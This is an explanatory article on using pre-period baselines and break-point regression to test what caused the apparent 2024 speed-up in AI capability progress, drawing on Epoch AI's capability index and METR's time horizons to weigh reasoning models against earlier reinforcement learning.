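# Testing what caused recent AI progress by comparing it with the period before

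## What is a pre-period baseline test?

A pre-period baseline test checks a claim about what caused a change by looking at the time before the supposed cause was present. In artificial intelligence research, the claim is usually that AI models have begun to improve faster and that one driver is responsible, such as training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model), better data, a new training method, or AI systems that do part of the research themselves. The test is whether the pattern was already present in the pre-period, the time before the driver appeared or changed. If models were improving just as fast then, there is no speed-up for the driver to explain. If they had already sped up by the time the driver arrived, something else started the speed-up.

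Such claims are common because progress did speed up. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps an index of model capability, the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, were introduced at roughly the same time. That timing is weak evidence that they caused the speed-up, because AI companies change many things every year, and anyone who looks only at what came afterwards can match almost any of those changes to a change in the rate of progress.

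Epidemiologists use the same reasoning and call it interrupted time series analysis. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) uses the example of Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, it estimates that admissions after the ban were 11% below the earlier trend. That trend, carried forward, is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the ban. In an AI test, the counterfactual is the baseline, which is the pre-period rate of progress projected past the driver's arrival. Comparing average scores before and after would be useless, because the best later models nearly always beat the earlier ones and every driver would appear to have worked.

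### Two measures of capability

The test needs one number per model, on a scale that stays usable for years. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score) rarely lasts that long. Epoch AI estimates that most saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get close to full marks and further gains no longer register.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who developed the method, assume that each model has a single capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that the model's score depends on the gap between the two:

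score = σ(α·(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how steeply scores climb on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty gets 73%, and a model two units above gets 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the real scores. This is possible because different benchmarks have some models in common. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard benchmark, the middling model's scores help put both benchmarks on the same scale. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

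An ECI value has no natural unit. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, so ten points is half the gap between them. The arbitrary scale doesn't affect a baseline test, because the test compares rates. If every score were doubled or raised by 50, a trend that became twice as steep would still be twice as steep. A bigger concern is the assumption that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so the mix of benchmarks somewhat affects which models appear to be ahead.

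The other measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, and expresses capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. One takes a person about three seconds (pick out the shell script from four file names); another takes eight hours (make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster). Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted this curve:

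probability of success = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability of success is 50%, which is why the usual figure is called the "50% time horizon". The estimated horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025.

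A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. It does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, points out. It also does not imply reliability, because horizons for 80% success are four to six times shorter. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models when it moved to a new version of its task suite. Most of the new values fell within the old error ranges, but a baseline and the scores compared with it should still come from the same version.

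Researchers read the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-minute horizon gains 2.3 minutes in the first year and 7.5 in the second. Someone who fitted a straight line to each year's minutes would therefore report that progress had more than tripled in speed, even though the doubling time hadn't changed. On the logarithmic scale, the slope measures doublings per year, so the line becomes twice as steep if the doubling time falls from eight months to four.

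Some evidence supports this reading. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their capability score (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so a steady trend on one measure should look fairly steady on the other. But equal distances on the logarithmic scale are not equally hard to cover. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take a human 2 minutes are, on average, nearly as difficult for AI as tasks which take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Even so, horizons computed as if difficulty rose evenly were almost identical, after rescaling, to the paper's direct estimates of each model's ability.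 This helps a baseline test, because METR's curve may work better as an ability score than as a measure of task length.

Neither measure's formula uses release dates, which are needed only to plot the scores against time. The formulas therefore don't build a particular growth path into the trend.

### The equation

The test usually follows the frontier, the best score that any model has reached up to a given date. With t for time in years and T for the break date, the date at which the trend changes, the frontier is

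score = a + b·t + c·S + d·S·(t − T)

where S is a switch, 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. Travis-Lumer, Goldberg and Levine (2022), in *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis*, use the same form to study deaths in Israel during the Covid-19 pandemic. Before T the last two terms vanish. What remains is the baseline, with a as the starting score and b as the rate of progress per year. Leaving S at zero after T as well gives the counterfactual.

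The coefficient c is a level jump, a one-off rise after which progress returns to its old rate. The coefficient d is a slope change, a lasting change in the rate itself. After the break the frontier climbs at b + d a year, and the slope ratio is

(b + d) / b

A ratio of 1 means that the rate did not change, and a ratio of 2 that it doubled.

A jump and a slope change can be hard to tell apart at first. Suppose that the frontier stands at 130 on the break date and that the baseline is 8 points a year. A level jump of 7 points and a slope change from 8 to 15 points a year would both put the frontier at 145 a year later. They would first differ in the second year, at 153 for the jump and 160 for the slope change, and with only a handful of frontier models a year, the difference may take even longer to show. The type of driver gives some guidance on which to expect, since a technique that every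 company adopts once should, on its own, produce a jump, while a driver that keeps yielding fresh gains should change the slope. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to decide which shape they expect before they look at the outcome, because picking the best-looking shape afterwards makes them more likely to find an effect in random noise.

Researchers also need a date for T, which Italian law fixed in the smoking study. In AI, they often also want to find out when the trend changed, so they either set T at the driver's arrival and estimate c and d, or have a computer try many dates and keep the one that fits best. They can also leave the later data out of the fit. *The Customer Is the Builder* does this for one of its checks. It fits the time-horizon trend only to frontier models from before a break that it associates with coding agents, then compares the projection with later models.

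### Drivers with a start date and drivers without one

A driver with a start date, such as a new training method, fails the test if the break in the trend came before it. A method's start date is when it was first used in a model that could have moved the frontier, which may be well before the public heard of it. The fitted break date is an estimate, so a driver that started a month or two after it has not clearly failed. It clearly fails only if the gap is larger than the uncertainty in the break date.

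Training compute was already growing throughout the pre-period, so the order of events cannot show whether it caused the slope change. The test has to compare quantities instead. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds k points to the frontier, and there are g tenfold increases a year. Compute then contributes k·g points a year, which the baseline already includes. For compute to explain any of the slope change, k or g must have risen.

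An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose k is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and g is 0.5 tenfold increases a year, so compute supplies 5 points of a baseline of 8 points a year. Progress then speeds up to 15 points a year. For compute to explain the whole increase of 7 points, its contribution must rise from 5 to 12. That requires compute to grow 2.4 times as fast as before, each tenfold increase to be worth 24 points instead of 10, or a smaller rise in both. Researchers can look for evidence of each of these changes. If k did rise, they then need to find out why, because a new training method may be getting more out of the same compute, in which case both compute and the method contributed to the speed-up.

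### A worked example

On an imaginary index, the frontier starts at 100, gains 8 points a year for two years, and then gains 15 points a year. These rates are close to Epoch AI's estimates for before and after April 2024.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline carried forward | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 |
| Frontier | 100 | 108 | 116 | 131 | 146 |

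In the equation, a is 100, b is 8, c is 0, d is 7 and T is year 2. The slope ratio is 15/8, or about 1.9. A company says its new training method caused the speed-up.

Suppose first that the method was introduced nine months after the break. By then the frontier had reached about 127, five points above the baseline, and the method had contributed to none of those five points, so the claim that it started the speed-up fails. The company could instead claim that the original cause ran out and its method kept the fast rate going. The figures in the table cannot rule that out, but it is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

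If the method instead entered frontier models in year 2, just as the trend bent, the timing is consistent with the claim. The 14-point gap between the two rows at year 4 is the most the method could have added by then, if nothing else changed.

The remaining possibility is that there was no break. Suppose instead that the frontier had gained 15 points a year from the start, reaching 130 in year 2 and 160 in year 4. A chart that began in year 2 would show the same climb as in the table, and the company could present it just as confidently. The pre-period shows that there was no break, because b is already 15, d is zero and the slope ratio is 1.

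### What a result can establish

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If the measurements are sound and the dates are right, a driver that arrived after the break, or that kept growing at the same pace and with the same effect, did not cause the change in trend. A driver that passes is still only a possible cause, as is everything else that arrived at about the same time.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues explain this asymmetry. Influences that stay constant or change slowly, such as the age of a population, are already part of the pre-period trend, so they do not distort the comparison. Events that coincide with the intervention can distort it because the earlier trend does not include them. In Italy, a new blood test for coronary events had been coming into use since 2000, and a healthy-eating campaign at the time of the ban could also have lowered admissions. Epidemiologists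 address this problem by adding a control group that was not subject to the measure, using places that introduced it at different times, or checking whether the effect reverses after the measure is withdrawn. These checks are harder to apply to AI because companies have little reason to give up a training method that works, and competitors tend to copy it. Differences in when companies adopted a method are probably the closest available substitute for a control group.

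People can also easily confuse the cause of a speed-up with the cause of progress. In the compute example, growing compute supplied 5 of the 8 points gained each year before the break. If neither its growth nor its effect changed, it still supplied 5 of the 15 points a year afterwards, but none of the 7-point increase. So compute can drive AI progress without having caused the speed-up. By contrast, a new driver that accounted for all 7 extra points would explain the entire speed-up but less than half of the progress afterwards.

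The distinction matters for predicting what would slow progress. If the contributions simply add up, removing the new driver would return progress to its earlier rate of 8 points a year. Freezing compute at its current level would also slow progress, from 15 points a year to 10, even though compute did not cause the speed-up.

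## How do researchers establish that progress sped up, and when?

Capability scores scatter around any trend, so a chart of them nearly always seems to bend somewhere. To check whether a bend is real, researchers fit the scores with one straight line, then with two lines that meet at a break date. Two lines will fit better even if the trend never changed, because they are more flexible, so the improvement has to be larger than the extra flexibility alone would produce. On the evidence so far, AI progress probably did speed up in 2024, but the size and date of the speed-up are both quite uncertain.

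### Fitting one line and then two

Researchers first select the frontier models, which discards most of the data. In its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI started with 149 models and kept 17.

She then fits one straight line by least squares. A computer finds the line with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

In the two-piece fit, the lines have to meet, so the level jump c in the earlier equation is zero and only the slope change d remains. To find the break date, analysts fit both slopes together at each candidate date and choose the date with the lowest RSS. They leave out dates near either end, because a line that rests on one or two models can fit them almost perfectly.

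The two-piece fit can never have the higher RSS, since one straight line is simply two pieces with the same slope. A fair comparison therefore needs a penalty for the extra freedom. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) supplies one:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, k is the number of estimated quantities, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with every added quantity. Researchers choose the fit with the lower total. One line requires estimating a starting level and a slope, so k is 2. Two joined lines require estimating a starting level, two slopes and the break date, so k is 4.

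Suppose that there are sixteen frontier models, and that the RSS is 40 for one line and 20 for two.

| | RSS | 16·ln(RSS/16) | k·ln(16) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line (k = 2) | 40 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 20.2 |
| Two joined lines (k = 4) | 20 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 14.7 |

Halving the squared error improves the first term by 11.1, and the penalty for the two extra quantities is 5.5, which leaves a difference of about 5.5 in favour of the break. The two fits would have tied if the second RSS had been about 28. Raising e to half the BIC difference gives an approximate Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one account than under the other. For the invented data, it is about 16 to 1 in favour of the break.

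Many analysts also report the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 for each quantity instead of ln(n). With sixteen points, ln(n) is 2.8, so the AIC penalizes a break less.

### Why a search finds breaks that are not there

A computer search over thousands of possible break dates is more likely to find a bend by chance than a test of one date fixed beforehand. If an analyst ran twenty independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%. Neighbouring break dates share nearly all their data, so the real risk is lower than that, but it is still well above 5%. The BIC only partly corrects for this, because it penalises the break date as if it were an ordinary coefficient.

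The econometrician Donald Andrews published the standard correction in 1993. His test calculates the usual statistic for a change at every permitted date, takes the largest, and compares it with the largest value that the same search would typically find in data with no break. In the simplest case, where one coefficient may change and the search skips the first and last 15% of the data, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to between 8 and 9. The invented example would score 13 at its best date (the fall of 20 in the RSS, divided by a residual variance of 20/13), so it would exceed the higher threshold too. But the published thresholds assume long series and depend on the type of model, so they are at best a rough guide for sixteen points on a rising trend. Simulation is safer. The analyst generates thousands of straight-line frontiers with realistic scatter, runs the same search on each, and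 counts how often the best bend looks as convincing as the one in the original data.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. Their procedure tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when an additional break is not statistically significant. It also gives a confidence interval for the date of each break. The procedure would suit testing whether a second speed-up followed the one in 2024.

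Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how well such a search works on AI capability scores. In a typical run, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years and doubled the pace of progress at the start of 2027. They then estimated the models' capabilities from the benchmark scores alone and fitted two lines to the frontier without fixing the break date in advance. They counted a speed-up as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a set threshold.

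With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. It detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise had a much larger effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection would probably also take longer than two to three months with real data, because the simulation had about 60 models a year and Epoch AI's December data set had about 37.

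But the method also detected a speed-up in 38% of the simulated histories that had none. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the method never missed a real speed-up, at the 38% rate a detection would multiply the odds that progress had sped up by only 2.6. Ho and colleagues call their procedure "ad hoc" and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm.

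On the real scores, their search put the break in April 2024. Progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on the paper's scale, a slope ratio of 1.95. This was just short of the twofold threshold, so the method did not detect a speed-up. They also tried a simpler check without a search, extending the trend from the start of September 2024 and comparing it with the next year's best models. The projection was slightly too low.

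### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI examined the same question more fully in December 2025, using its rescaled index. Its standard index leaves out models from before 2023. To get a longer pre-period, the researchers relaxed that rule and covered December 2021 to December 2025. They tried 5,000 break dates across the middle 80% of the period and obtained these results:

| | Best estimate | 90% range |
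|---|---|---|
| Rate before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The BIC was 50.4 for one line and 47.0 for two, which Epoch AI converts to a Bayes factor of 5.7. This is moderate support for two lines, noticeably weaker than in the invented example. The researchers also drew 2,000 new data sets at random from the 17 frontier points, allowing points to repeat. Two lines had the better AIC in 90% of these data sets and the better BIC in about 80%.

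Those percentages show that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. They don't measure the risk of a false alarm, because each new data set came from real scores that already contained the bend. To estimate that risk, the researchers would have had to run the search on simulated frontiers with no bend.

The baseline rate of 8 points a year rests on very little data. In Epoch AI's published scores, only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before 8 April 2024, and four of those six are from before 2023. The earliest, DeepMind's Gopher, has a score of 104 with a range of 82 to 110. The baseline rate also averages over very uneven progress. The frontier gained almost 15 points in the three months between Gopher and GPT-3.5, but less than one point in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

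Epoch AI urges caution about the scores from before 2023 but says that leaving them out would not substantially change its conclusions, though only two frontier models from before April 2024 would then remain. The December analysis also did not test a smooth curve that steepens gradually, which could fit the data better than a single line without having a break date. Epoch AI examined that possibility in April 2026, when it compared eight curves.

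The researchers ran the same two-piece fit on METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, a 40% faster rate would mean doubling every five. Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, but the estimated dates are six months apart and the estimated sizes differ. The measures are also not fully independent, because many of the same models set the records on both.

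In a newer comparison, published in September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This time the researchers sorted the record-setting models by type instead of searching for a break date. They drew one line through ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another through thirteen reasoning models, the last of them Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

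These lines overlap for more than five months and do not have to meet. When the reasoning line begins on 12 September 2024, it is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at about 132.6. This fit therefore includes a jump of nearly 5 points as well as a change in slope, whereas the December fit assumed there was no jump.

The newer result is good evidence that the fast pace lasted, because its rate of 14 points a year up to mid-2026 is close to the 15 that Epoch AI found in data up to the end of 2025. It is much weaker evidence of when the change happened, because sorting models by type builds the suspected cause into the fit. Progress also varied widely around the average of 6 points a year. The best non-reasoning score went from 126.2 to 126.5 between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then rose by 11 points in the year that ended with GPT-4.5.

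### METR's doubling times

METR raised the possibility of a speed-up before Epoch AI dated one. In the first version of its time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR wrote that the seven-month doubling trend "may have accelerated in 2024".

The current version gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lies further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They still treat a faster recent trend as unproven, because only seven frontier models came out in 2024 and 2025, and they leave a formal test for a break in the trend to future work. Their estimate from 2024 models alone was sensitive to the choice of tasks. The doubling time was 143 days on the full set, but about three months in an exploratory analysis that left out the shortest tasks.

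METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) brought both newer models and a revised set of tasks. METR calculated the doubling time on each set:

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure of 197 days uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.

A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, takes the update as confirmation of a speed-up that had previously rested on six data points. Even the old tasks give a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which supports that reading to some extent. The further drop to 89 days is weaker evidence because it comes from the change of tasks. On the new set, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates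 and raising the later ones makes the trend steeper even if the models are unchanged. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty but considers them an improvement overall.

Each longer period in the table also contains the shorter ones, so dividing 197 by 89 does not compare the slope before a break with the slope after it. The shortest period begins just after a pause. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version has one of 3.6. Epoch AI's index was almost flat over the same months. Some of the rapid growth from 2024 onwards may therefore have been catching up after the pause.

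More data would normally help distinguish a temporary burst from a lasting change. Later measurements should show whether the pace slows again in 2026 or 2027, as the LessWrong commentary predicts. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as in January.

But the best models are now close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results. Kwa and colleagues explain that measuring a horizon of a given length requires many tasks of about that length that the model completes about half the time. The new set has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR has timed people on just five of them and relies on estimates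 for the other 26.

The uncertainty was already large for horizons well below 16 hours. METR estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes. That range spans just over two doublings, or about six months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Kwa and colleagues point out that such errors tend to move all models up or down together, so the slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon. This is less true at the top of the range, because the longest tasks mostly affect the newest models. If those tasks are easy for their length, only the recent horizons come out too high, and the trend looks steeper than it is.

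Even without a speed-up, the horizon would soon have exceeded what these tasks can measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, puts the best horizon early in 2026 at about five hours and estimates that the 2019–2025 trend would have raised it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. At the 89-day rate, counting from Claude Opus 4.5, it would have passed 16 hours in April. A model that reaches 16 hours that early is some evidence against the slower trend. But the current tasks cannot measure how far past 16 hours each new model is, which researchers would need to know to tell whether progress has since held its pace, slowed down or sped up again.

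## Did the 2024 speed-up begin before reasoning models?

The baseline test does not rule out reasoning models as the cause of the 2024 speed-up. Most estimates place the break in the trend in the spring, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. If those estimates are right, reasoning models came too late to have started the speed-up. But the estimated dates are less certain than they look, and the usual fitting method gives too early a date if a new kind of model makes scores jump. The test also does not rule out the reinforcement learning (RL) that produced reasoning models, which scores a model's attempts and reinforces the successful ones.

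### Three suspects

An analyst on LessWrong ran the full test on METR's time horizons. For models that had set a record, two joined lines had a lower BIC than one straight line. To check whether a few models caused the bend, the analyst removed a random 20% of the points and repeated both fits, doing this a few thousand times. The two-line fit remained good enough that the analyst treated the bend as real and looked for a cause.

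The faster trend seemed to begin in February or March 2024, and the analyst considered three possible causes. The oldest was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI had released a model trained this way, InstructGPT, in January 2022, so RLHF was already part of the baseline. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that companies had started using much more of it or that it had suddenly become more effective.

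Reasoning models came too late to explain the start of the speed-up. o1-preview came out about six months after the fitted break, and by then several models that did not write out long reasoning were already on the faster trend. Moving the break a month or two later would still put it months before o1-preview.

The last possible cause was an undisclosed technique. The analyst thought this unlikely, because a method that permanently changed the trend would have become common knowledge by now. This argument is weak, since companies disclose little about training, and a collection of small improvements might involve no single secret that could leak.

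None of the three explanations fit well, so the analyst leaned towards reasoning as the least unlikely. That may be right, but the timing test did not show it. Elimination works only if the list of explanations is complete, and this one left out changes in training data, which a reader proposed instead.

### How firm is the date?

A reader who had used this kind of regression in the late 1980s and early 1990s doubted that the break date was stable and expected it to vary by several months. The analyst went back to the reduced data sets and collected the break date from each:

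| Percentile of the fitted dates | Break date | Approximate calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | mid-May 2024 |

The dates extend more than a year before the median but barely past it. A fifth of them fall within a few days in May. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, and this kind of search often picks the exact date of a data point, so the sharp upper limit probably reflects when one model happened to be released.

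Removing 20% of the points also understates the uncertainty, because any two of the reduced data sets share most of their models. The usual correction would double the spread, which would move the upper limit only to the end of May, still more than three months before o1-preview. But that correction is meant for well-behaved estimates, which break dates are not, and it doesn't account for errors in the horizons themselves.

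Korenblit, a data science student, also fitted METR's data, allowing for measurement error in the tasks. The fit showed a break in early 2024, with a slope more than seven times as steep afterwards. But a straight line fitted almost as well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win". Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, a month after o1-preview's release.

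| Data | Analyst | Break date |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizons | LessWrong analyst | February to April 2024 |
| METR horizons | Korenblit | early 2024 |
| METR horizons | Epoch AI | October 2024 |
| ECI | Epoch AI | 8 April 2024 (90% range March 2023 to August 2024) |

Analysts using the same organisation's measurements have dated the speed-up both before and after the first reasoning model's release. That considerably weakens the case against reasoning models as the cause of the speed-up, although most of the estimates still fall before September.

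### Why a jump makes the break look early

The joined-lines method can date the speed-up too early because it doesn't allow for a sudden jump in level. Suppose the frontier followed a slow line until September 2024, then jumped by c points and began to climb d points a year faster. The fast line, extended backwards, would cross the slow one c/d years before the jump.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models, the jump is about 4.7 points and the slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year. The lines therefore cross 0.6 years before the jump, at the start of February 2024, when nobody had released a reasoning model. A fit that requires the lines to meet would put the break closer to September, because of the models released that spring and summer, but still too early, possibly by several months.

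A fitted break in the spring is thus roughly what we would see whether reasoning models caused the speed-up or something else started it in the spring. To tell which happened, we need to look at how the frontier moved between the spring and the release of the first reasoning models.

On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3 Opus held the record at the end of February 2024 with 126.5. Two OpenAI models then raised the record slightly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took it to 130.0 on 20 June. Over that period the record rose at a rate of 11 points a year, faster than the earlier baseline of 8. But no model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet until September, and if the period is extended to the day before o1-mini's release, the rate falls to 6.5 points a year, below the baseline.

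The case for an earlier speed-up on this index therefore rests on less than four months of data and disappears with a different end date. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Claude 3 Opus a range of 122 to 129. o1-mini then raised the record by 6.6 points in a day, after it had risen 3.8 points in the previous eighteen months.

### RL before long reasoning

METR's tasks, which are largely software work, give more support to an early start. One reader of the LessWrong analysis pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept up well with o1 on such tasks without writing out long chains of reasoning. People suspected at the time that Anthropic had trained it with RL on problems that a computer can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. If so, RL could have started the speed-up in mid-2024, with reasoning models as a later product of the same method.

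Another reader preferred RL for a similar reason. In 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published GRPO, a method that made RL easier for others to adopt. But a company may have used something similar earlier, or may have needed many months to get the published method into a leading model. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, according to Epoch AI's May 2025 essay *How far can reasoning models scale?*

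RL fits the spring and summer of 2024 better than reasoning models do, but partly because nobody outside the companies knows when they began using it. The suspicion that RL contributed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from how well the model performed. If analysts infer when RL began from the improvement it is supposed to explain, the timing test cannot rule it out. A dated account from Anthropic of how it trained the model would be more useful here than another fit to METR's data.

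### Comparing the two kinds of model

In another reply on LessWrong, a commenter suggested fitting separate trend lines to the reasoning models and the rest, instead of searching for a date. The analyst did this, adding models that had not set records, and considered the result good evidence that reasoning caused the speed-up, but noted that companies might have started using much more computing power for RL at the same time.

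Using separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models removes the problem of the early break date, but nearly all the later models are reasoning models. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model. From then on, the line for reasoning models will also reflect anything else that changed in recent models. The two kinds can be compared at the same time only during the overlap of about five months.

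Pairs of related models from around the overlap are more informative:

| Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 (129.4) | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (139.7) | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 (135.2) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 (136.2) | 1.0 |

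The DeepSeek pair gives the cleanest comparison because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so both models share the same original training on text. Something in the reasoning stage added more than six points within a month. GPT-4o is only o1's likely predecessor, but Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to its reasoning training rather than to a large increase in training compute. Google's pair shows almost no gain, so the size of the jump evidently depends on how well a company does the reasoning training.

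These comparisons support a jump. They do not explain why scores kept climbing so fast afterwards.

The line between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also blurred. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites the non-reasoning version of Grok-3's strong performance on a mathematics competition to suggest that xAI trained it on the outputs of reasoning models. The best non-reasoning score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, and training on such outputs may account for part of the rise. This partly answers the objection that non-reasoning models were on the faster trend too, but only for models released after reasoning models existed, which excludes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

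### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the separate lines against seven other curves on four measures of capability. Two were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The researchers built the other two using a method close to the ECI's. One combines results from several sets of mathematics problems, and the other uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

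| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The rate never changes |
| Reasoning split | Each kind of model has its own line, so both a jump and a slope change are possible |
| Two-piece line | The slope changes once, if the BIC favours a break |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The rate keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
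| Power law | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The rate grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Scores head towards infinity at a finite date |

The researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted the scores of later models that were not used to fit it. They fitted the curves to the early part of the data, predicted the later scores, added one more observation, and repeated the process. Their main measure was the average size of the errors over the next six months. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, doesn't automatically favor flexible curves, because a curve that fits noise will usually predict later scores badly.

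They also prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, and one of these drew straight lines between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, separating reasoning models from other models performed best overall. Reasoning models showed a jump, then a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and leaving out a single observation or a short stretch of data could change the ranking. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a speed-up than of any particular curve.

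This comparison is still the closest to a direct test of model type against break date, and model type fit the data better. The comparison slightly favored the reasoning split, because that split allowed a jump and the two-piece line did not. A fairer alternative, which none of the eight curves provided, would have been two lines with a jump between them and a free break date. If fitting that curve had put the break in September 2024 without any information about which models reasoned, the case for reasoning would be much stronger.

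The three measures that sped up are also not independent evidence of a speed-up, because they share many models and all depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both fields, which suit RL because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers.

### WeirdML as a comparison group

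WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of a speed-up.

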